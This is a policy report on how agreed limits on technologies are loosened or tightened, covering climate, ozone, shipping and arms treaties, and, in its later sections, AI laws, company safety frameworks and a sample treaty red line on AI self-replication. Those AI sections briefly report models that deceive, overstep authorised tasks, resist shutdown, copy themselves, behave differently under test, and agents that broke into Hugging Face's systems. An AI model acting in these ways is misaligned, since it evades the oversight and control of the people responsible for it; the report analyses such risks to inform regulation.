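Past the threshold, giving a red chip cost a player €1 and returned only €0.45 on average, with €0.05 coming directly and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20. A selfish player would therefore keep it. But each of the five players gained the same €0.45, or €2.25 in total, so the group did best if everyone gave everything.

The players each proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three versions of the game, the players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient") and saw the average grades. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The fourth version had no review.

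| Outcome | Effect of adding a review |
|---|---|
| Group targets | Significantly higher with a review after the pledges or at the end |
| Pledges | Higher in all three versions, and at least weakly significant in each (p < 0.10) |
| Contributions, review after the pledges or between stages | No significant change |
| Contributions, review at the end | 19 per cent higher, not quite significant (p = 0.11) |

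In every version, pledges fell short of the targets and contributions fell short of the pledges. Even the 19 per cent increase lowered the average chance of catastrophe only from 84 to 62 per cent. Review seems to have worked indirectly, by leading players to propose higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Players contributed more when they had pledged more and expected more from others. At the end, reviewers gave worse grades for the same contribution to players who had pledged more.

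One or two people who gave little in the first stage usually spoiled a group's result, because others then cut their own contributions. Of the 39 groups, 11 gave at least 75 chips, and only one of those 11 groups had a player who had given little in the first stage.

With nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also played the real game only once, so they could not respond to a player's bad grade in a later round, as governments can under Paris. On the other hand, the students saw exactly what each player gave, while countries express their pledges in different units. Barrett and Dannenberg wanted governments to supplement pledge and review with agreements on particular gases and industries, such as the HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted four months later.

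### Describing a problem or naming a date

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, reviews research on how the climate is changing, what damage to expect and how to limit it. Its reports should be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy, and the same rule applies to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The ozone treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel answers narrower questions, such as whether makers of asthma inhalers can manage without CFCs, by what year and at what cost. It also examines requests for exemptions and recommends how much to allow.

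Governments find it harder to evade a panel's finding about what one industry can do than a finding about how much the world must cut. If a panel finds that the world must cut a solvent by 45 per cent, ten governments can all agree and each wait for the other nine. If it finds that dry cleaners could stop using the solvent within four years for $200 a machine, a government that refuses has to explain why its own dry cleaners are different. Parson's history of the ozone treaty gives technology assessments of this kind much of the credit for the treaty's rapid tightening.

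Comparing the two panels is not a fair test, though, because CFCs came from a few companies, whereas carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of the economy. The ozone treaty's panel also advised on methyl bromide, which growers gave up much more slowly. And the IPCC does assess solutions: it estimated in 2022 that measures costing $100 per tonne or less could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. Governments did not make these much deeper cuts even though they knew they were feasible.

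An IPCC report can have more influence when a national body turns it into a specific proposal. In 2018 the panel found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. In May 2019 Britain's Climate Change Committee advised the government to adopt a net-zero target for 2050, and Parliament made it law within two months. British law also requires the committee to recommend a national limit on emissions for each five-year period. Ministers can choose another figure but must publish their reasons. They set the first six limits at the recommended level.

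### When governments believe a panel

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared many environmental assessments in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They found that an assessment has more influence when its audience considers it relevant, credible and legitimate. Officials consider a report relevant when it addresses a question they currently face, credible when they believe its facts are right, and legitimate when they think its authors treated their interests fairly.

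People can reject a report as unfair even when its figures are accurate. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research group, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and placed India and China among the top five. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain objected that the ranking treated methane from subsistence rice farming like exhaust from American cars, and gave poor countries too small a share of what the oceans and forests absorb. The dispute was mostly over how to divide responsibility, a question that more accurate measurements could not have settled.

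Bringing more governments and companies into a panel can make it more legitimate, but it also gives them a chance to steer it. In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, replaced. The next year the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and Watson lost. The memo may not have decided the vote, since many developing countries also preferred Pachauri, who turned out to be unsympathetic to the oil industry.

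Companies have a less obvious kind of influence when a panel depends on them for facts. Engineers from companies that used CFCs reduced this risk on the ozone panel. More openness to industry does not always weaken rules. The airline industry's mistake about UV-328 initially led the Stockholm Convention's parties to ban the chemical without an exemption that aircraft turned out to need.

Governments have the most direct control over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the groupings might have affected the coming Paris talks over who had to cut more. The scientists kept the material in the full report. Approving a summary does not always stop governments from disputing its findings later, though it should make doing so awkward. In December 2018, two months after governments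 had approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

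## How are agreed limits loosened, and what prevents it?

Governments that dispute the evidence for a limit can also try to loosen the limit itself. They can leave the treaty, repeal or postpone the rule, grant exemptions or stop punishing breaches. A limit can also weaken without any decision, if changes in technology make a fixed number less restrictive.

### Leaving a treaty

Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never accepted the ban. Their governments argued that the threat had grown since they joined and that they needed every means of slowing an invasion. They promised to obey the other laws of war. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines under the treaty, but mines are cheap to replace. In December 2025 Poland said it would start making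 them again.

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in March 2025, for much the same reasons. Critics had warned that its exit would make other exits easier. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the mine treaty. The timing doesn't show that one exit caused the others, since all these governments were reacting to the same war.

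### Repealing a rule or ceasing to enforce it

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which gave it a legal basis for limiting them. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded that finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two main reasons. The agency now thinks the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to protect the global climate, and it argues that the standards could not have made a material difference to the climate anyway. Its limits on traditional pollutants such as nitrogen oxides remain.

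How long the repeal lasts may depend on which of these reasons the courts accept. A later administration could restore the standards if the courts accept only that the agency may judge them futile, but only Congress could do so if the courts agree that the law gives the agency no power to set them. The repeal took effect in April, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, and states and health groups have challenged it. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November, as were separate challenges to the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

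A government can also keep a rule but remove the penalty for breaking it. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing American fuel-economy standards to zero but left the standards in law.

Exemptions also loosen limits without changing their text, as they did for methyl bromide. In April 2025 President Trump gave dozens of coal plants two extra years, until July 2029, to meet the stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals that the EPA had adopted in 2024. The Clean Air Act allows this if the necessary technology is not available and the exemption serves national security.

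### The EU's 2035 car target

In 2023 the EU decided that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide. The European Parliament approved the law by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*. The EU has been retreating from the target since 2025, ten years before carmakers had to meet it.

The first change applied to an earlier step, a 15 per cent cut from 2021 levels that took effect in 2025. According to the European Parliament's *EP fast-tracks vote on flexibility measures for carmakers*, carmakers may now average their results over 2025 to 2027, so a company that misses the target in one year can make up for it in another. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 cut from 100 to 90 per cent, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10 per cent with low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels.

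Parliament's environment committee went further on 4 November 2026, voting 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5 per cent. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports that carmakers could use steel credits worth up to another 7.5 per cent, but the committee's lead negotiator said they would not have to compensate for the combustion cars they sold. Small electric cars made in the EU would count as 1.4 cars each, which would make a carmaker's average emissions look lower. The committee also wants to lower the 2030 target for vans from the 50 per cent cut in current law to 35 per cent.

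Suppose a carmaker's petrol cars emit as much as the average new car did in 2021. Without any credits, a cut of 87.5 per cent would let petrol cars make up one in eight of its sales, provided the rest were electric. If it instead sold hybrids that emitted half as much, they could make up one in four sales.

The committee's version was more lenient on carmakers than a compromise France and Germany reached on 15 October, according to Leroy's *Le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (2026). By 7 December there were also plans to scrap the requirement to offset the remaining 10 per cent, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026). None of this is law yet, and the full Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position in December.

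### The shipping rules that never took effect

IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for ships in April 2025. It set a basic target and a stricter one for the greenhouse gases released per unit of fuel energy, both tightening between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed either target would buy "remedial units", and would pay more per tonne for missing the basic one. The money would go into a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries cut their shipping emissions.

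Formal adoption of the plan in October 2025 needed two-thirds of the votes. Before the meeting, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. The delay gave opponents another chance to change the text.

The framework survived a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. On 4 December, in the next round, the members again put off a decision and approved the outline of a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date. The outline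 gives no figures. It would also let shipping companies invest in green projects and keep the returns instead of paying into the fund, so a company could profit from missing its target.

The rules would now take effect in 2029 and apply to ships from 2030, two years later than planned. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). That is a serious concern because flag states have to enforce the rules. But World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that most countries backed the framework's core design, so the search for unity gave a handful of opponents much of the influence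 of a veto.

### When technology overtakes the number

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of supplier countries formed in 1987. Its members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. An Iranian Shahed-136 drone carries only about 50 kilograms, but for well over 1,000 kilometres, and Russia has used thousands of drones of this type against Ukraine. Members added weaker controls on lighter systems in the 1990s, but the strictest controls still start at 500 kilograms, so they would not stop a member from exporting a similar drone. Iran is not a member, so a lower threshold would not have stopped its exports.

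A fixed numerical limit can also become too strict. In the 1990s the United States repeatedly raised the speed above which it restricted computer exports, because ordinary office machines kept reaching it.

### How well the defences have held

A non-regression clause lets officials tighten a standard but not weaken it. The American law on appliance efficiency has had one since 1987. In January 2001 the Energy Department required new central air conditioners to be 30 per cent more efficient. The next administration tried to reduce this to 20 per cent, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the clause protected the standard from the moment the department published it. The stricter standard took effect in 2006.

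Officials have also tried to get around the clause by redefining products. In 2020 the department created a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, exempt from the existing limits. It reversed this in 2022, but another appeals court found the reversal badly reasoned. In May 2025 the department directly challenged the clause by proposing to weaken or rescind standards for more than a dozen products.

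The clause binds the department but not Congress, which revoked new efficiency standards for tankless gas water heaters in the same month. The procedure Congress used can make a limit harder to restore than it was to adopt, because an agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

EU trade agreements contain weaker versions. The agreement with Britain forbids either side from lowering its environmental protection below its level at the end of 2020, but only where this affects trade or investment between them. Such an effect is hard to prove. In 2017 the United States lost a case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement with a similar test. The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting some workers, but not that these failures had affected trade in the way the agreement required. The EU does not appear to have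 won a ruling against a partner for weakening an environmental limit.

Notice periods have delayed withdrawals more often than they have prevented them. The mine and cluster munitions treaties both require six months' notice, and no country that gave notice reversed its decision. Both treaties also prevent a withdrawal from taking effect while the withdrawing country is at war. Ukraine therefore could not leave the mine treaty, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

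A notice period for leaving a treaty can allow time for talks, but a government can evade it, as North Korea's record under the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. North Korea gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left, after talks with the United States. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it said it needed to wait only for the remaining day.

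Money that companies have already spent on meeting a limit can help protect it. Suppose a power station has paid $100 million for filters that cost $5 million a year to run. Repeal would save it only the $5 million a year. By 2018 American power companies had spent more than $18 billion to comply with the 2012 mercury limits, and their trade associations asked the EPA to keep them. In 2020 the agency withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but left the limits in force. The stricter limits of 2024 would have required new spending, and many plant owners welcomed exemptions from them.

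Carmakers pay for cleaner technology in every car they build, so repealing the standards keeps saving them money. In June 2026, their main American trade group told a court that reinstating the federal climate standards during the litigation would have "disastrous consequences" (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). Companies had invested heavily in electric cars by then, but many were losing money on them. In December 2025, Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, mostly from cutting back its electric plans.

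Shipowners have a different reason to support a common limit. The International Chamber of Shipping wants IMO rules to replace regional carbon charges so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The group therefore supports global rules, but not necessarily strict ones.

Courts have been most useful when an agency tried to remove a limit without adequately justifying the change or without writing a new rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must justify a repeal as carefully as a new rule, and the government adopted a revised version in 1984. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court refused the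 Trump administration's request to throw out a stricter limit on soot. The administration can still try to weaken the limit by writing a new rule and defending the evidence for it. Judges can do much less when a legislature repeals a law or a government leaves a treaty by the proper procedure.

### When loosening is right

Some limits deserve to be loosened. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others. Later research suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared, and by the early 1980s the agency had exempted most of this work. Many of the people who judged the risks wanted to do the experiments, which is a reason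 for caution. But guidelines that could never be relaxed would have held back research on medicines such as synthetic insulin for little benefit.

The countries that left the mine treaty argued instead that their circumstances had changed. The treaty's supporters reply that governments wrote the ban for wartime, so the prospect of war is the worst reason to abandon it.

The possibility of leaving can also persuade states to join. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a state if relations with its neighbour stay peaceful, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour becomes a threat, in which case keeping the limit would cost it 200. If it could never leave, its expected result would be

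0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

so it would stay out. If it could leave after six months and the wait would cost it 20, the result would be

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7

and it would join. The drawback is that the treaty would then restrain this state only while restraint was cheap. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner reached a related conclusion about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and to sustain, provided that using one is costly enough to discourage governments from doing so routinely.

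In experiments by Gallier and colleagues, players who could never reduce their contributions started with much lower ones, which supports the idea that permanence makes people cautious. But those players were already in the game, so the experiments did not test whether they would have refused to join.

### Whether tightening is more common

No published study appears to count how often international technology limits have been tightened and how often they have been loosened. Studies of related subjects give partial answers. Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer examined 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that standards had generally become stricter and more alike. Those were national policies, and the study ends before the recent rollbacks. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals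 from multilateral agreements after 1945, which is few compared with the tens of thousands of ratifications. Withdrawal is only one form of loosening, though, since states can also weaken a treaty without leaving it.

A proper count would also need to weigh each change by its effect. After 2010 the EPA tightened its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles several times, weakened those for cars in 2020, tightened them again, and then removed the standards for all vehicles in one decision in 2026. Counting each decision equally would show more tightenings than loosenings, even though none of the standards remain.

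## What has happened to AI limits after they were adopted?

Legislators and AI companies have been revising their first limits on AI for about three years, tightening some and loosening others. In 2026 the EU passed a law that added two bans to its AI Act and postponed many of the Act's other rules. The leading companies now watch for more dangers than they did in 2023, but have withdrawn some of their firmest promises.

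### How the EU added two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026. The review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs to change and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.

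Adding a ban to the Act requires ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. The Commission cannot add a ban itself, but it can add uses to, or remove them from, the Act's separate list of high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet safety requirements. An addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

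The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Officials reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents and found that Article 5 did not cover tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But most of the governments they consulted in May 2025 had seen no need for new bans, and only about a tenth of the 547 public consultation responses proposed any.

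By the time the report appeared, legislators had already agreed to close the gap. In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok began generating sexual deepfakes, millions of them according to The Record. Spain's government says in *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026) that it proposed a ban in January. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on one by 7 May. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's own proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The scandal therefore did more than the scheduled review to bring the ban about. It also helped that legislators could attach the ban to the "digital omnibus", a bill to amend the Act that was already under negotiation.

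The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans, one covering realistic sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covering child sexual abuse material. A company breaks them if it sells a system to produce such material, or if its system can foreseeably produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the duty can become stricter as safeguards improve, like a best-available-technique clause.

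The EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement. The maximum fine is large, at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but it may not deter a small operator with no office or assets in Europe.

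### What the same law postponed

| Rule | Original AI Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Safety requirements from August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Machinery | Covered directly | Mostly moved to separate machinery rules |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level | Employers support its development, with no guaranteed level |
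| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From August 2026 | From December 2026 for systems already on sale |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, but this only partly explains the new dates. According to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Council preferred fixed deadlines, and the final law uses those latest dates even if the standards arrive sooner.

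The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules, because any system already on the market when they take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale. Developers update AI products often, so many of these exemptions may not last long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a significant design change.

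The omnibus removed none of the original bans, and it strengthened enforcement in one respect. The EU's AI Office can now inspect and fine more of the companies that build products on their own general-purpose models.

### A threshold counted in calculations

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. A company can try to show that its model should not count, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation. The omnibus did not change the threshold, but the Commission can raise or lower it by the faster procedure that it uses for high-risk systems.

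A fixed threshold like this one can cover more models over time and still miss new models as capable as those it once covered. More models cross it as companies spend more on computing, and Epoch AI, a research group, had counted over 30 by June 2025. But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, matching a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 0.6 × 10²⁵ the year after, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. California's 2025 law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and requires a state agency to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

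The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, relies on a moving benchmark instead. Companies that sign it promise state-of-the-art risk assessment and safeguards for their riskiest models, and the code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond existing industry best practice. This standard is closer to the strictest of the three German technology clauses than to the Act's own "generally acknowledged state of the art". But the companies do much of this research themselves, so one that publishes a better safeguard may raise its own obligations. Each company also proposes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

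### Three company frameworks

Companies began to set limits for themselves before most governments did. They set them in safety frameworks, where a developer lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the precautions it will take if they do. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that now have one. The contents of these frameworks have become stricter in some ways and looser in others.

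| Company | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review (2026) | Defence against sophisticated insiders (2025); promise to pause (2026) | Could lower its safeguards (2024); has a separate appendix on competitors (2026) |
| OpenAI | Self-replication and concealed abilities (2025) | Tests of persuasion (2025) | May adjust its requirements (2025) |
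| Google DeepMind | Manipulation and resistance to shutdown (2025); stronger security (2026) | Separate threshold for models that acquire resources and copy themselves (2025) | Its own adoption may depend on others' (2025) |

Anthropic's pause commitment was the closest thing to a red line in any of these documents. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of ability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to PC Gamer, the company believed that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

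Anthropic's earlier commitment was less absolute than its reputation suggested. The 2023 version allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself, but he thinks it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly. The policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after version 3.0.

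OpenAI's change was smaller than news reports suggest. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a "high" one with suitable precautions. But the old ceiling applied to the risk that remained after precautions, so a dangerous model with strong enough safeguards could have passed under either version. The new clause on competitors is a clearer loosening. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, finds the new one better organised but "[not] much of a commitment", because it does not specify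 how certain the company must be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Three months later, the EU's code of practice named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the code and California's law, covers the subject again. An outside rule seems to have made OpenAI return to a risk it had dropped on its own.

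In September 2025, two months after the code came out, Google DeepMind added the risks of manipulation and of models resisting shutdown to its framework (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The timing suggests that the code had some influence, though researchers were also finding such behaviour in tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 version with better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement.

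### Google's promise about weapons

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google adopted principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles, although it also lacked some of the required certifications.

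Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it. The new principles refer to international law and human rights, which do not rule out every AI weapon. Schelling's argument about conspicuous lines fits this case well, because Google kept the ban for more than six years without gradually weakening it, and no equally clear line replaced it when Google abandoned it.

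### Whether the limits changed what companies did

As with treaties, compliance alone proves little, so the informative cases are those in which a limit became hard to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The limit changed conduct, since the company filtered the model's answers and tightened security. But eight days earlier, the prospect of having to meet the security standard had led the company to narrow it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

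OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case so far. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a finished product in a competitive market and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is less clear that the published framework was responsible, because a model that deceives its users is also a poor product and OpenAI was already facing criticism over the Medicare breach. The decision also concerned a release, while Anthropic's abandoned promise had covered training.

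There is even less evidence about the EU's original bans. Authorities had no enforcement rules for the first 18 months, and the Commission acknowledges in its review a lack of practical experience with the bans.

Across these cases, lawmakers and companies have mostly loosened the limits that were about to restrict what companies could do. The EU delayed its high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment as its models grew more dangerous. Many of the new limits cover abilities, such as self-replication, that had not yet forced a company to hold anything back. The ban on sexual images is an exception, since it applied to products already in wide use, but few large companies wanted to defend those products.

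Three years is too short to tell whether this will last. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had greatly tightened it within three years of adopting it, but an observer in 1973, three years after the Clean Air Act, could easily have concluded that the American car limits had failed.

The law on company frameworks has also changed since Anthropic wrote the first one. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers may still rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any important change and their reasons for it within 30 days. The law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, as players did in the experiments by Gallier and colleagues.

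## Which design features would let international AI red lines tighten?

AI companies can rewrite their own limits at any time, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but governments that agree on an international red line would need a procedure for changing it. They would also need to know how to make an outright ban stricter. They could extend it to more behaviours, less capable systems or earlier stages of development, or demand stronger proof that a system is safe.

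The Global Call's proposed ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation could tighten in all four ways. A first version might cover only systems that copy their own weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) to another computer. Later versions could cover other ways a system might copy itself. The first version might bar the release of a system that copies itself in 50 of 100 test runs, and a later one could lower the threshold to 5.

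A ban that applies only at release can come too late. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Governments could require testing earlier in stages, starting with tests before a company uses a model internally and later adding tests during training.

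Stronger proof depends partly on the number of test runs. If a system never succeeds in 100 runs, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. A developer would need about 3,000 runs without a success to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More runs don't help if the model detects the test and behaves differently in it, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests.

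Governments could also shift the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before going further, but this could stop development altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A strict proof requirement would then work like the German nuclear clause in the Kalkar case, blocking a system until the proof existed.

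### A sample red line on self-replication

The table divides such a ban into five parts, with invented numbers.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Fixed ban | No party shall allow an AI system to create a working copy of itself, or a successor that carries on its task, unless a responsible person has authorised it. |
| Annex | For each known route to such a copy, the Annex sets a test and a maximum success rate. No party shall allow the release of a system that exceeds that rate. |
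| Assessment body | Thirty independent experts examine each newly reported route within 30 days and recommend a test and a maximum rate. |
| Review date | The parties review the Annex every six months. Unless they decide otherwise, the tests apply before internal use from the second year, and during training from the third. |
| Decision rule | The parties change the Annex by consensus, by a two-thirds vote or by opt-out. |

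The ban is broad and would change only by ordinary amendment, which keeps the conspicuous line that Schelling's argument favours. The Annex holds the parts likely to go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same structure, and its general ban covered the Novichok attack before any schedule listed the agent. The automatic steps in the fourth row are modelled on the 1987 ozone treaty, under which the cut to 50 per cent would have gone ahead even if later talks had failed.

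The hardest word to define in the sample is "authorised". Companies already run thousands of copies of a model at once, and ordinary software starts new ones when more customers arrive. Requiring a person to approve each copy would stop these services, but letting a person approve all future copies in advance would leave the ban with very little effect. The Annex could require each authorisation to state how many copies may run, on whose computers and for how long.

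Experts would also disagree about the tests, whose design affects what is banned as much as the numerical limit does. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and access to their own files, so they did not have to break out of a secure system. Under a 5 per cent limit, a test like this would have barred both models, while one that required an escape might have barred neither.

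### One new route under three decision rules

Suppose the Annex lists only the copying of weights. Researchers then discover that an agent can rent computers and use its own answers to train a second model, which carries on the agent's task. The fixed ban forbids this because it covers successors. But no test covers it, so a company could release a system without knowing it could do this.

The treaty has 60 parties, five of which host the companies that build the most capable models. The assessment body recommends a new test after its allotted 30 days. Three parties object, including one of the five host states. Arranging a vote would take another 30 days, and the change would take effect 30 days after the vote. Under the opt-out rule, parties would have 45 days to object to the recommendation, without a meeting.

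| Decision rule | Time until the test applies | Parties bound | Host states bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No date while anyone objects | 0 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| Two-thirds vote | 90 days | 60 of 60 | 5 of 5 |
| Opt-out | 75 days | 57 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

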